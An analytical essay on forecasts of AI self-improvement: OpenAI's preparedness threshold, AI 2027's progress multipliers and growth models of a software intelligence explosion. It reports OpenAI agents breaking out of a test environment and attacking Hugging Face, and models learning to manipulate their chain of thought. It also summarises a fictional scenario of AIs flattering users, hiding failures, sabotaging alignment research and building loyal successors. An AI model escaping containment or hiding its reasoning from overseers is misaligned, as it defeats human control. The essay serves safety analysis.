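OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies 20 weeks per generation in 2024. The indicator measures elapsed time and counts all progress, whether it comes from AI labour, human ideas or more chips. It corresponds to a 5x speed-up of overall capabilities progress over a 2024 baseline, while Anthropic's comparable threshold is 2x.

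At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also put them in place during development, even for a model it never plans to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

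The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be current. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, but in September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both indicators in OpenAI's self-improvement threshold trigger too late, that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", and that the policy has a built-in escape hatch. If "several months" means three, and a generation takes four weeks, OpenAI would go through about three generations before it could confirm that the pace was sustained. The critique proposes that an independent body should trigger a halt once AI succeeds half the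 time at tasks that take people two months. That would be easier to check, but it would measure what a model can do rather than how fast models are improving.

Perplexity could supply part of the missing definition. If developers agreed on how large a fall in perplexity counts as a generation, they could measure how long each generation takes. But o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says this reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Perplexity might therefore miss much of the step that the framework uses as its example.

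### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI has already applied the Critical level to another category. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Several safety experts told Fortune that the models seemed to have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

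OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its new model Astra might warrant a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and then restricted Astra to more secure computing environments. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra within days.

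The restrictions slowed work on Astra. In the training workloads OpenAI examined, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. But other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI says researchers will naturally find other uses for computing power that new controls free up.

As OpenAI has applied its policy, the Critical level leads to restrictions that can end within weeks. It is doubtful that this would be adequate for self-improvement. The 25 days between the preliminary evidence on Astra and the final rating would be almost a whole model generation at the fivefold pace. If a halt covered only the model that crossed the threshold, OpenAI could also use the freed computing power to build that model's successor.

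### Hoping for ten while treating five as critical

Altman's 10x refers to the speed-up in research, while the framework's 5x threshold refers to the speed-up in model improvement. If software research went ten times faster and computing power kept growing at its old pace, models would improve about 7 times faster with software accounting for two-thirds of progress, but only 4.6 times faster with software accounting for two-fifths. In the second case, OpenAI could do a decade of research in a year and stay just below the threshold. A decade of research in a month would exceed it many times over on either assumption.

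A better way to reconcile them is to treat 5x as a checkpoint. OpenAI set the threshold because AI might advance too fast for its "current oversight practices", so better oversight could make the same pace acceptable. On this reading, OpenAI hopes for 10x provided its safeguards are ready before progress reaches 5x.

*The Gentle Singularity* gives this reading limited support. Altman puts solving alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available, not before speeding up research. OpenAI's statements from 2026 fit the reading better. *Research acceleration* lists benefits of automated research but says they don't necessarily mean OpenAI should pursue rapid self-improvement. It also says the company doesn't yet know how to get to full self-improvement safely.

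Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks the research community should greatly accelerate deep learning, especially in the short term. He wants companies to scale their models only as far as their confidence in safety allows, and he favours steering automated research towards alignment and slowing down where necessary. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up. By contrast, Altman ended *The Gentle Singularity* with the hope of scaling "smoothly, exponentially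 and uneventfully" through superintelligence.

The position is consistent, but it depends on OpenAI stopping when it would lose the most by doing so. A company at 5x would be gaining on its competitors every week, and Pachocki's reason for working on self-improvement is competition. In his reply, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI isn't trying to steer away from self-improvement. Kahn finds Pachocki's essay circular, since its strongest reason for building smarter AI quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Pachocki seems aware of the pressure to continue, and he wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce the policies instead of asking the public to rely on voluntary ones.

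OpenAI could also try to accelerate alignment research by 10x while keeping capabilities below 5x. This is close to what the safety plan needs, and OpenAI had already set out to build an automated alignment researcher in its 2023 Superalignment programme. In August 2026 it moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments first, a small example of favouring one kind of research over another. But Pachocki describes past progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with general AI progress. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made early assistants both better behaved and more useful. If new alignment methods have the same double effect, it will be hard to accelerate alignment much more than capabilities.

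OpenAI's dates give a rough idea of how much more alignment research might have to speed up than capabilities research. The research intern and the automated researcher are 18 months apart. Suppose this is the early window, in which the intern is useful but too weak to scheme successfully, while its successor may be strong enough to do so. Fitting ten years of alignment work into that window would require an average speedup of about 6.7 times, while capabilities research stayed below the fivefold threshold. The window could also be shorter, because OpenAI's main way of checking its models is becoming less reliable. It has been to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

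## The progress multipliers in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a date for each step in its scenario and estimates how much faster AI research would then go, whereas OpenAI gives a date for its automated AI researcher but doesn't estimate the speedup. In the scenario, AI takes over research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, during 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

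The numbers come mostly from the takeoff supplement by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster. They ask how long AI would take to go from doing an AI company's coding to surpassing people at everything, if training compute stayed fixed and only software improved.

### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path into four milestones:

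- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes tasks 30 times as fast.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is well beyond any human. Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, counted in doublings of the value of their work.
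- An artificial superintelligence has that kind of lead in every cognitive task, compared with the best and the median professional in each field.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Projected date (80% range) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
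| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3–380) | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) | December 2027 |

The human-only time is how long OpenBrain's staff would need to reach the next milestone with the same chips but without help from the AI they had just built. The projected dates assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 because one appears then in the story.

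The multiplier compares AI with humans at the same stage of research, so a high value doesn't guarantee that fast improvement will last. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that human researchers would halve every year. With a multiplier of 100, AI would halve it every 3.65 days, but if humans would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI would run out after 18 to 36 days.

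### How faster coding becomes a multiplier of 5

Faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, so Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how abundant coding labour could get more out of the same chips. They guess a range for each of five effects.

| Effect of superhuman coders | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Compute can go to the most urgent project | 1.5–3x |
| Researchers find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2–2x |
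| Bugs and unattended runs waste less compute | 1.2–2x |
| Each experiment tests more things | 1.1–1.5x |
| Identical AIs share blind spots | 0.8–1x |

The largest effect comes from concentrating compute. Suppose a company gives its best team 20% of its chips. Giving the team all of them would make it perhaps only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could work nearly five times as fast, and the company could use all its chips for whatever mattered most that week.

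The middle of each range (the square root of the low end times the high end) gives the combined estimate:

**2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8**

The simulation also gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. That range is right only if the errors in the five guesses are independent. The product would be 1.9 if all five were at their low ends and 18 if all were at their high ends. The errors could easily be correlated, since several guesses depend on how well researchers can manage with smaller or fewer experiments.

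Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5 and stress that it is a guess. The list leaves out some benefits, such as help with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure. On the other hand, the same technique gives an implausibly high result for the next milestone. (In the story the superhuman coder delivers only 4x.)

### Three estimates behind the 25

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first add seven more factors, including 2–8x for better choices of experiment because many AIs think about each one, and 1.5–5x because each AI has better judgement. Combined with the coder's own speed-up, these give a multiplier of 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900.

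They set this result aside because it "feels too high" and because they trust their two other estimates more. Some evidence also suggests that lists of this kind overestimate the speed-up. In earlier interviews, AI company employees' estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5x, but their estimates of the separate effects behind it multiplied to about 14x.

The 5x for superhuman coders has the same weakness, since it comes from the same kind of list. The 417 is about 17 times the final figure of 25. If that excess were spread evenly over all twelve factors, the coder's multiplier would fall from 5.8 to about 1.8. The excess may instead lie mostly in the guesses about judgement, which the coder's estimate doesn't use. Still, lowering 5.8 to 5 is a small correction, given how far the same method overshot at the next step.

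The next estimate starts with an imaginary company whose researchers all work 30 times faster, and changes it step by step until it matches the definition of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Step | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster, with the same compute | 7 | Informal polls, adjusted |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | Brainstorming |
| All of them are as good as the best | 2.5 | Survey of eight people |
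| They are nearly all copies of one another | about 0.5 | A "wild" guess |
| **Combined** | **26 (90% range 8–139)** | |

The figure of 7 depends on how much research slows down when compute is short, because a researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for the same amount of work. Only a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers asked about this slowdown. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. A Twitter poll with 185 responses instead asked machine-learning researchers how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times.

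Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the 60% to 40% because work at the leading companies probably needs more compute than the respondents' own. They then extrapolate from ten times less compute to thirty times less and get 22% of the normal pace per hour of work. Their formula gives 26%, which would make the first step nearly 8x instead of 7x. The choice of 40% affects the result much more than this error does. The unadjusted 60% would give about 14x, and the most pessimistic answer in the poll, 20%, would give less than 3x.

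The 2.5 is based on answers from the authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25x. Because a real company already has some excellent people, Kokotajlo and Lifland count half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

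The last estimate uses the March 2024 interviews with AI company employees. The interviewers asked five current or former employees to imagine "30 AI-powered copies of each person at your company", all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. Their estimates of how much faster overall capabilities progress would go ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because about half of progress comes from growing compute, which the copies wouldn't accelerate. They then multiply by 2.5 because the superhuman AI researchers would all be as good as the best employee. The result is 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

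AI 2027 calls the close agreement between its step-by-step estimate of 26 and its interview-based estimate of 24 surprising, and settles on 25. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends, and without it they would be about 10 each. The step-by-step estimate is also halved because the AIs would share blind spots. The interview-based estimate has no such penalty, even though the employees had imagined copies of a whole varied workforce. With the same penalty, it would fall from 24 to about 12.

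### Beyond the human range

Nobody can survey companies staffed by researchers better than any human, so the two highest multipliers extend the pattern found among people. The eight friends also estimated how much of the gap between median and best researchers comes from "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Their median answer was 3.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this smaller figure because engineering would no longer be scarce by then. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so they calculate:

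**25 × 3.25² ≈ 250**

AI 2027 puts artificial superintelligence a further 1.25 times that distance away. Repeating the tenfold gain at the same rate would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18, and bring the total to roughly 4,400. AI 2027 forecasts that returns will shrink by then, so it uses a factor of 8, which gives 2,000.

This assumes that research taste keeps paying off far above the human level. AI 2027 argues that differences in skill show no sign of levelling off at the top of the human range, and that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were as good as possible. That is a fair reason to expect some room above the best human, but it gives little basis for estimating how much. The authors compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

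Very large multipliers are also hard to interpret. Once AI makes discoveries that unaided humans would never have made, the time humans alone would need is infinite, and so is the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't know how to handle this, but they think the story would go much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

### From human-only years to months

The dates depend as much on how long each step would take humans alone as on the multipliers. For the first gap, from coder to researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. They give a 25% chance that it needs only new training tasks, which would take human engineers about two years. They give a 60% chance that it needs much more training compute or the solution to an unsolved scientific problem, either of which would take about five years. Their combined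 median for the cases with a gap is four years.

The 19 years comes from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that reaching an AI as good as a median researcher takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that reaching the superhuman researcher takes five more. The total effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so it needs two more increases of that size:

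**15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years**

The answer is sensitive to the five-year guess. If that step took ten years instead, the next gap would take 60 years. Applying the same formula to one further stage gives the 95 years.

The forecast then converts these human-only times into median calendar times of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Dividing each human-only time by its calendar time gives the average multiplier during that stage.

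| Stage | Human-only time | Calendar time | Average multiplier | Multipliers at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 years | 0.3 years | about 13 | 5 and 25 |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 0.3 years | about 63 | 25 and 250 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 0.16 years | about 590 | 250 and 2,000 |

Each average falls between the multipliers at the two ends of its stage, as it should. The last two also match what a steadily rising multiplier would produce. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, from *a* to *b*, then

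**average multiplier = ln(*b* ÷ *a*) ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*)**

which gives 64 and 594. (For the first stage it gives 10. The median calendar time there is shorter than that implies, because it includes the 15% chance of no gap.)

The arithmetic is consistent because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the calendar times from the other two sets of numbers, so its consistency doesn't show that the estimates are right. If every human-only time were ten times as long, the calendar times would also be ten times as long, the averages would be the same, and superintelligence would be many years away.

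The medians also can't be added to get the median total time. The three calendar times add up to 0.76 years, which would put superintelligence in December 2027. The forecast's own median is later, April 2028, because each stage has a small chance of taking very long. Suppose two stages each have a 60% chance of taking a month and a 40% chance of taking ten years. The median for each is one month. But if the chances are independent, both stages are quick only 36% of the time, so the median for the two together is over ten years.

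### The authors' own dates

The dates in AI 2027 are earlier than the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and colleagues. In November 2025, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially any intellectual work), and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

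*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the supplement on when the superhuman coder will arrive. As of April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and had moved later by the time they published, but that changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work. The authors have since replaced their models and revised their dates.

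A later start would probably also mean slower progress afterwards. If the superhuman coder doesn't arrive until 2030, each advance in AI will have needed more computing power and research than the scenario assumes, and later advances probably will too. Under Lifland's median, the dates in the later rows of the table would therefore probably slip by more than three years.

### Time for the alignment team

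In AI 2027, about 200 OpenBrain employees have access to the company's most secret models. Of these, 140 work on capabilities and ten on alignment. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027. It flatters its users and hides its failures, but it isn't scheming. The scenario's early window lasts about six months, from Agent-3's arrival until September, when it is succeeded by Agent-4, which is scheming.

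In the story, the multiplier is 4x in March, 10x in June, 25x in August and 50x in September. If it rises smoothly between those dates, OpenBrain makes as much software progress in the six months as humans alone would make in about seven years, with three of those years' worth coming in the last month. The average multiplier is about 15x, not far below the 20x needed to fit ten years of alignment work into half a year.

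But alignment research in the story doesn't get that speed-up. Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capabilities research, because it has had little training in alignment and the subject is harder to train for. It can code experiments quickly, but people can't trust it to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. They need several days to check what it does in one day, and the judgement of about ten people is the bottleneck.

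In the race ending, the team finds signs in September that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 in October to keep using it. Agent-4 then builds a successor loyal to itself. December is probably the last month when people could have kept control, three months after the first signs of sabotage and nine months after the superhuman coder arrived.

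In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five, and hundreds more join by January 2028. It shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70x, and replaces it with Safer-1, which reaches only 20x but reasons in English that people can read. By January the team has an aligned model, Safer-2, and superintelligence follows in April. The team has about three months to solve alignment and another three before its AI is far beyond human understanding.

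Kokotajlo and colleagues say that hundreds of top researchers working alone would have needed many years to do the alignment work in the hopeful ending. Three months at 20x would be five years of work, so the ending assumes that alignment research speeds up at least as much as software research, which it had not done before the vote. After the vote, people can read the AI's reasoning, and many more of them do so.

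Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors would all agree that OpenBrain couldn't have been very confident of success. He said they tried for a while to write an ending in which the company had longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. In the story, China's leading company is only about two months behind.

### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that experiments will slow research however clever the AI is. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a largely respectful critique, doubts the 5x partly for this reason. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and progress depends on chips and data as well as talent, so automating 80% of the work would fall well short of a fivefold speed-up. AI might reach the scenario's eventual 2,500x by choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each,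 avoiding bugs that ruin half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment, but any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the present division of work doesn't limit the speedup. AI can more than double progress by choosing much better experiments, even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up at all. This is a good answer for the later milestones, where the AI has superhuman research taste. It is weaker for the superhuman coder, which needn't be any better than people at choosing experiments. For that milestone, the case rests on the five guessed effects.

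Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario to make it more readable. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he acknowledges that the team believes intelligence can get around a shortage of compute partly because of "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities", and partly because researchers in a survey mostly expected AI help to make them "somewhat faster". Many small gains then compound. That supports a multiplier above 1, but neither kind of evidence is precise enough to distinguish a multiplier of 5 from one of 2 with any confidence.

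The stacking of guesses is a more serious problem, because the published ranges leave out much of the resulting uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers. The wide ranges in their dates come from the human-only times, while the multipliers stay fixed at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. The interview-based estimate for the superhuman AI researcher ranged from 5 to 112. If the true figure were 5 rather than 25, and the later multipliers were proportionally lower, the last two stages would take five times as long, or about 18 months and 10 months.

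The FutureSearch forecasters seem to have assumed lower multipliers than AI 2027 does. They expected the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher to take humans 11.5 years, compared with 19 in AI 2027, but thought it would still take a full year with AI help. That suggests an average speed-up of about 12x, whereas AI 2027 puts the multiplier at 25x when the step begins. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, and only three people took part, but the disagreement is large.

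In a disclaimer from December 2025, AI 2027 accepts that its forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement and says there isn't enough evidence to do without it. That is a reasonable defence of making the forecast, but also a reason to read the multiplier of 25 as probably somewhere between 5 and 100.

Other objections concern the structure of the models. In the timelines model, which covers the years before the superhuman coder, AI that doubled researchers' speed also doubled the pace of progress. Lifland told AXRP that this was a mistake, because the easy discoveries run out and later ones take more work. He thinks the takeoff forecast avoids the mistake, since it compares AI with humans who face the same remaining problems. If humans would need three years from a given point, AI with a 5x multiplier would need three-fifths of a year.

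That defence is sound, but it makes the human-only times harder to estimate, because they have to allow for diminishing returns. Lifland calls those times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. The formula behind the 19 years implies that each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of the AI's research labour about four times. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model Kokotajlo and Lifland adapted, estimated two doublings in 2022 and 1.2 more recently. With 1.2, and the rest of the formula unchanged, the 19 years would become about 200 and the stage would last around three years instead of four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mainly measures how little compute new methods need to reproduce old results, and so gives too little weight to abilities that older methods couldn't reach with any amount of compute.

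The timelines model also contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, the multiplier halfway through a rise from 1.1 to 8.5 should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The error changed the median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months but didn't affect the takeoff multipliers.

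Second Thoughts also doubts that AI can become superhuman at everything inside a data centre. Waymo tested its self-driving cars on real streets for years, but learned that its idle cars honked at one another all night only after it rented a car park in San Francisco. A system that becomes superhuman at biology or business within weeks would have almost no time to learn such lessons. Lifland answers that large coding projects teach general skills that carry over to other fields, such as noticing when an approach isn't working. The objection is strongest against the forecast's final stage, which allows only two months for AI to extend its lead from AI research to everything else. It is weaker against the multiplier of 25, because a company can test AI research in its own data centres.

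Finally, the critique invokes Hofstadter's law, that things take longer than expected even after allowing for the law itself. Kokotajlo answered that this just restates the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. The models include allowances for unexpected delays, though nobody can say whether they are large enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times slower, the alignment team would have almost four years between the superhuman coder and the loss of control, instead of nine months.

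## Compression derived from growth models by Aschenbrenner and Forethought

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated their multipliers mostly by asking what a superhuman research team could do with its chips. Other forecasters start from growth models, which economists use to describe how much research effort a field needs to keep improving as the easy discoveries run out. Unlike a single multiplier, these models address whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up or slow down again.

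### A decade of algorithms in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he writes that automated AI researchers could probably fit ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computing power. He puts the trend at half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, so ten years of progress would multiply efficiency by 100,000. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student.

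Aschenbrenner bases his workforce estimate on the tens of millions of AI chips he expects companies to have by 2027. Assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, he calculates that those chips could do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers working day and night. A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. The company could instead run one million copies at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner expects the AI researchers to start by making themselves more efficient, so that before long all 100 million would run at 100 times human speed.

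The head count is very uncertain. At the 100 tokens per second assumed in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, the same chips would do the work of fewer than two million researchers. But the forecast doesn't depend much on the exact number, because Aschenbrenner expects only a tenfold speedup from roughly a million times more research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, that implies a labour weight of one-sixth. Even 0.3, the lowest weight that Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible, would give a speedup of about 63x. The formula isn't reliable at this scale, but 10x is a cautious estimate for such a large workforce.

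Aschenbrenner is cautious because he thinks computing power for experiments is the most important bottleneck. He still thinks AI researchers could get ten times as much out of the same chips, partly by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and unpromising experiments would reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. AI could also learn to predict results. An intern at one company told him that a senior researcher kept rejecting proposed experiments because he already knew how they would turn out.

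Large training runs would still take months, so Aschenbrenner expects a company to do only a handful during the explosive year. Each would combine several orders of magnitude of improvements found at smaller scale. He calls this "kind of scary", because models might improve in a few big jumps. Alignment researchers would then have fewer intermediate models on which to test their methods.

Aschenbrenner says the most compelling counterargument he has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies, perhaps because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that far fewer of them are strong researchers, that most worked on other topics until recently, and that they don't know what the companies have learned in private. Automated researchers inside a company would have that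 knowledge, so academics are a poor comparison. This reply weakens Bradbury's argument but doesn't show that labour can replace computing power.

### Returns to research effort

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. If *r* is 2, each doubling of all the research effort spent so far doubles software efficiency twice. On a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, who then work on the next improvement. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took:

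**time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before = 2^(1/*r* − 1)**

Suppose *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months. Each new doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it. The next doublings take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the infinite series would finish in less than two years if no other resource ran out. This is a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress driven by better software rather than more chips.

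If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, but the workforce has only doubled. The first doubling takes six months and the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

A decade of progress in one year doesn't require *r* to exceed 1. Aschenbrenner argues that the sudden increase in the workforce would be large enough to bring several orders of magnitude of progress even if the feedback couldn't sustain itself. The table shows how large the initial speed-up would have to be. On his trend, efficiency doubles every 7.2 months, so a decade contains about 17 doublings.

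| *r* | Each doubling takes | Initial speed-up needed for a decade in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less time than the last | 2x |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 5x |
| 1 | the same time | 10x |
| 0.7 | 35% more | 240x |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 60,000x |

If *r* is 0.7 and research starts ten times faster, the first year brings just under four years of progress. So Aschenbrenner is right that an explosion can slow down and still produce a lot of progress, but a decade of progress in one year requires either an *r* close to 1 or an enormous initial speed-up.

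He estimates *r* with a quick calculation. Algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. That is two doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, so *r* is about 2.

But this calculation attributes all of the progress to the researchers, although their computing power was also growing. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute also grew by half an order of magnitude a year, or 100-fold over the same four years. If experiment compute grew as fast and matters as much as labour, total research input grew about 32-fold and *r* is 1.33. In an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, only the labour half of that input would grow, so the effective *r* would fall to 0.67 and progress would fade. Given the same four years of history, progress would instead accelerate if better algorithms also reduced the compute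 each experiment needs, because both halves would then grow and *r* would again be 1.33.

More careful estimates are also close to 1. Davidson's recent figure is 1.2. Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gets 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's model also separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

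An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, which is well above 1, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2. The estimate is based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. The returns for efficiency are lower than those for capability in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

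An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations, but that figure reflects how little is known more than the odds of an explosion. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion happens in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for either would stop an explosion.

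Progress also accelerates only gradually when *r* is just above 1, the threshold for an "explosion". With *r* at 1.07, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the one before, so the pace roughly doubles after five orders of magnitude of progress. For any forecast about a single year, the initial speed-up matters far more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

### The dispute over computing power

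The main objection to all these forecasts is that experiments need chips, and a software explosion by definition has no extra ones. The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case even unlimited labour can speed up research only to a ceiling. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, a 2022 paper on how computing power contributes to research, assumes an elasticity of 1, as did Forethought's earlier work on software explosions.

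With equal weights on labour and compute, and an elasticity *e* below 1,

**highest possible speed-up = 2^(*e* ÷ (1 − *e*))**

Tom Davidson discusses the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table converts his figures into elasticities.

| Elasticity | Highest speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.71 | 6x |
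| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.87 | 102x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | no ceiling |

The research group Epoch AI raised this objection, citing an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that at such a value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a tenfold speed-up would also fail, since a millionfold increase in labour gives only 5.6x at an elasticity of 0.71. The speed-up reaches tenfold at about 0.77 and 24x at 0.83, so his forecast requires substitution to be only somewhat easier in AI research than in manufacturing.

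Davidson thinks labour can replace compute in AI research much more easily than economic estimates suggest, with an elasticity of substitution most likely between 0.83 and 1. He doubts those estimates partly because they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Most are short-run estimates, and longer-run ones are closer to 1, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise when their mix of inputs changes. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

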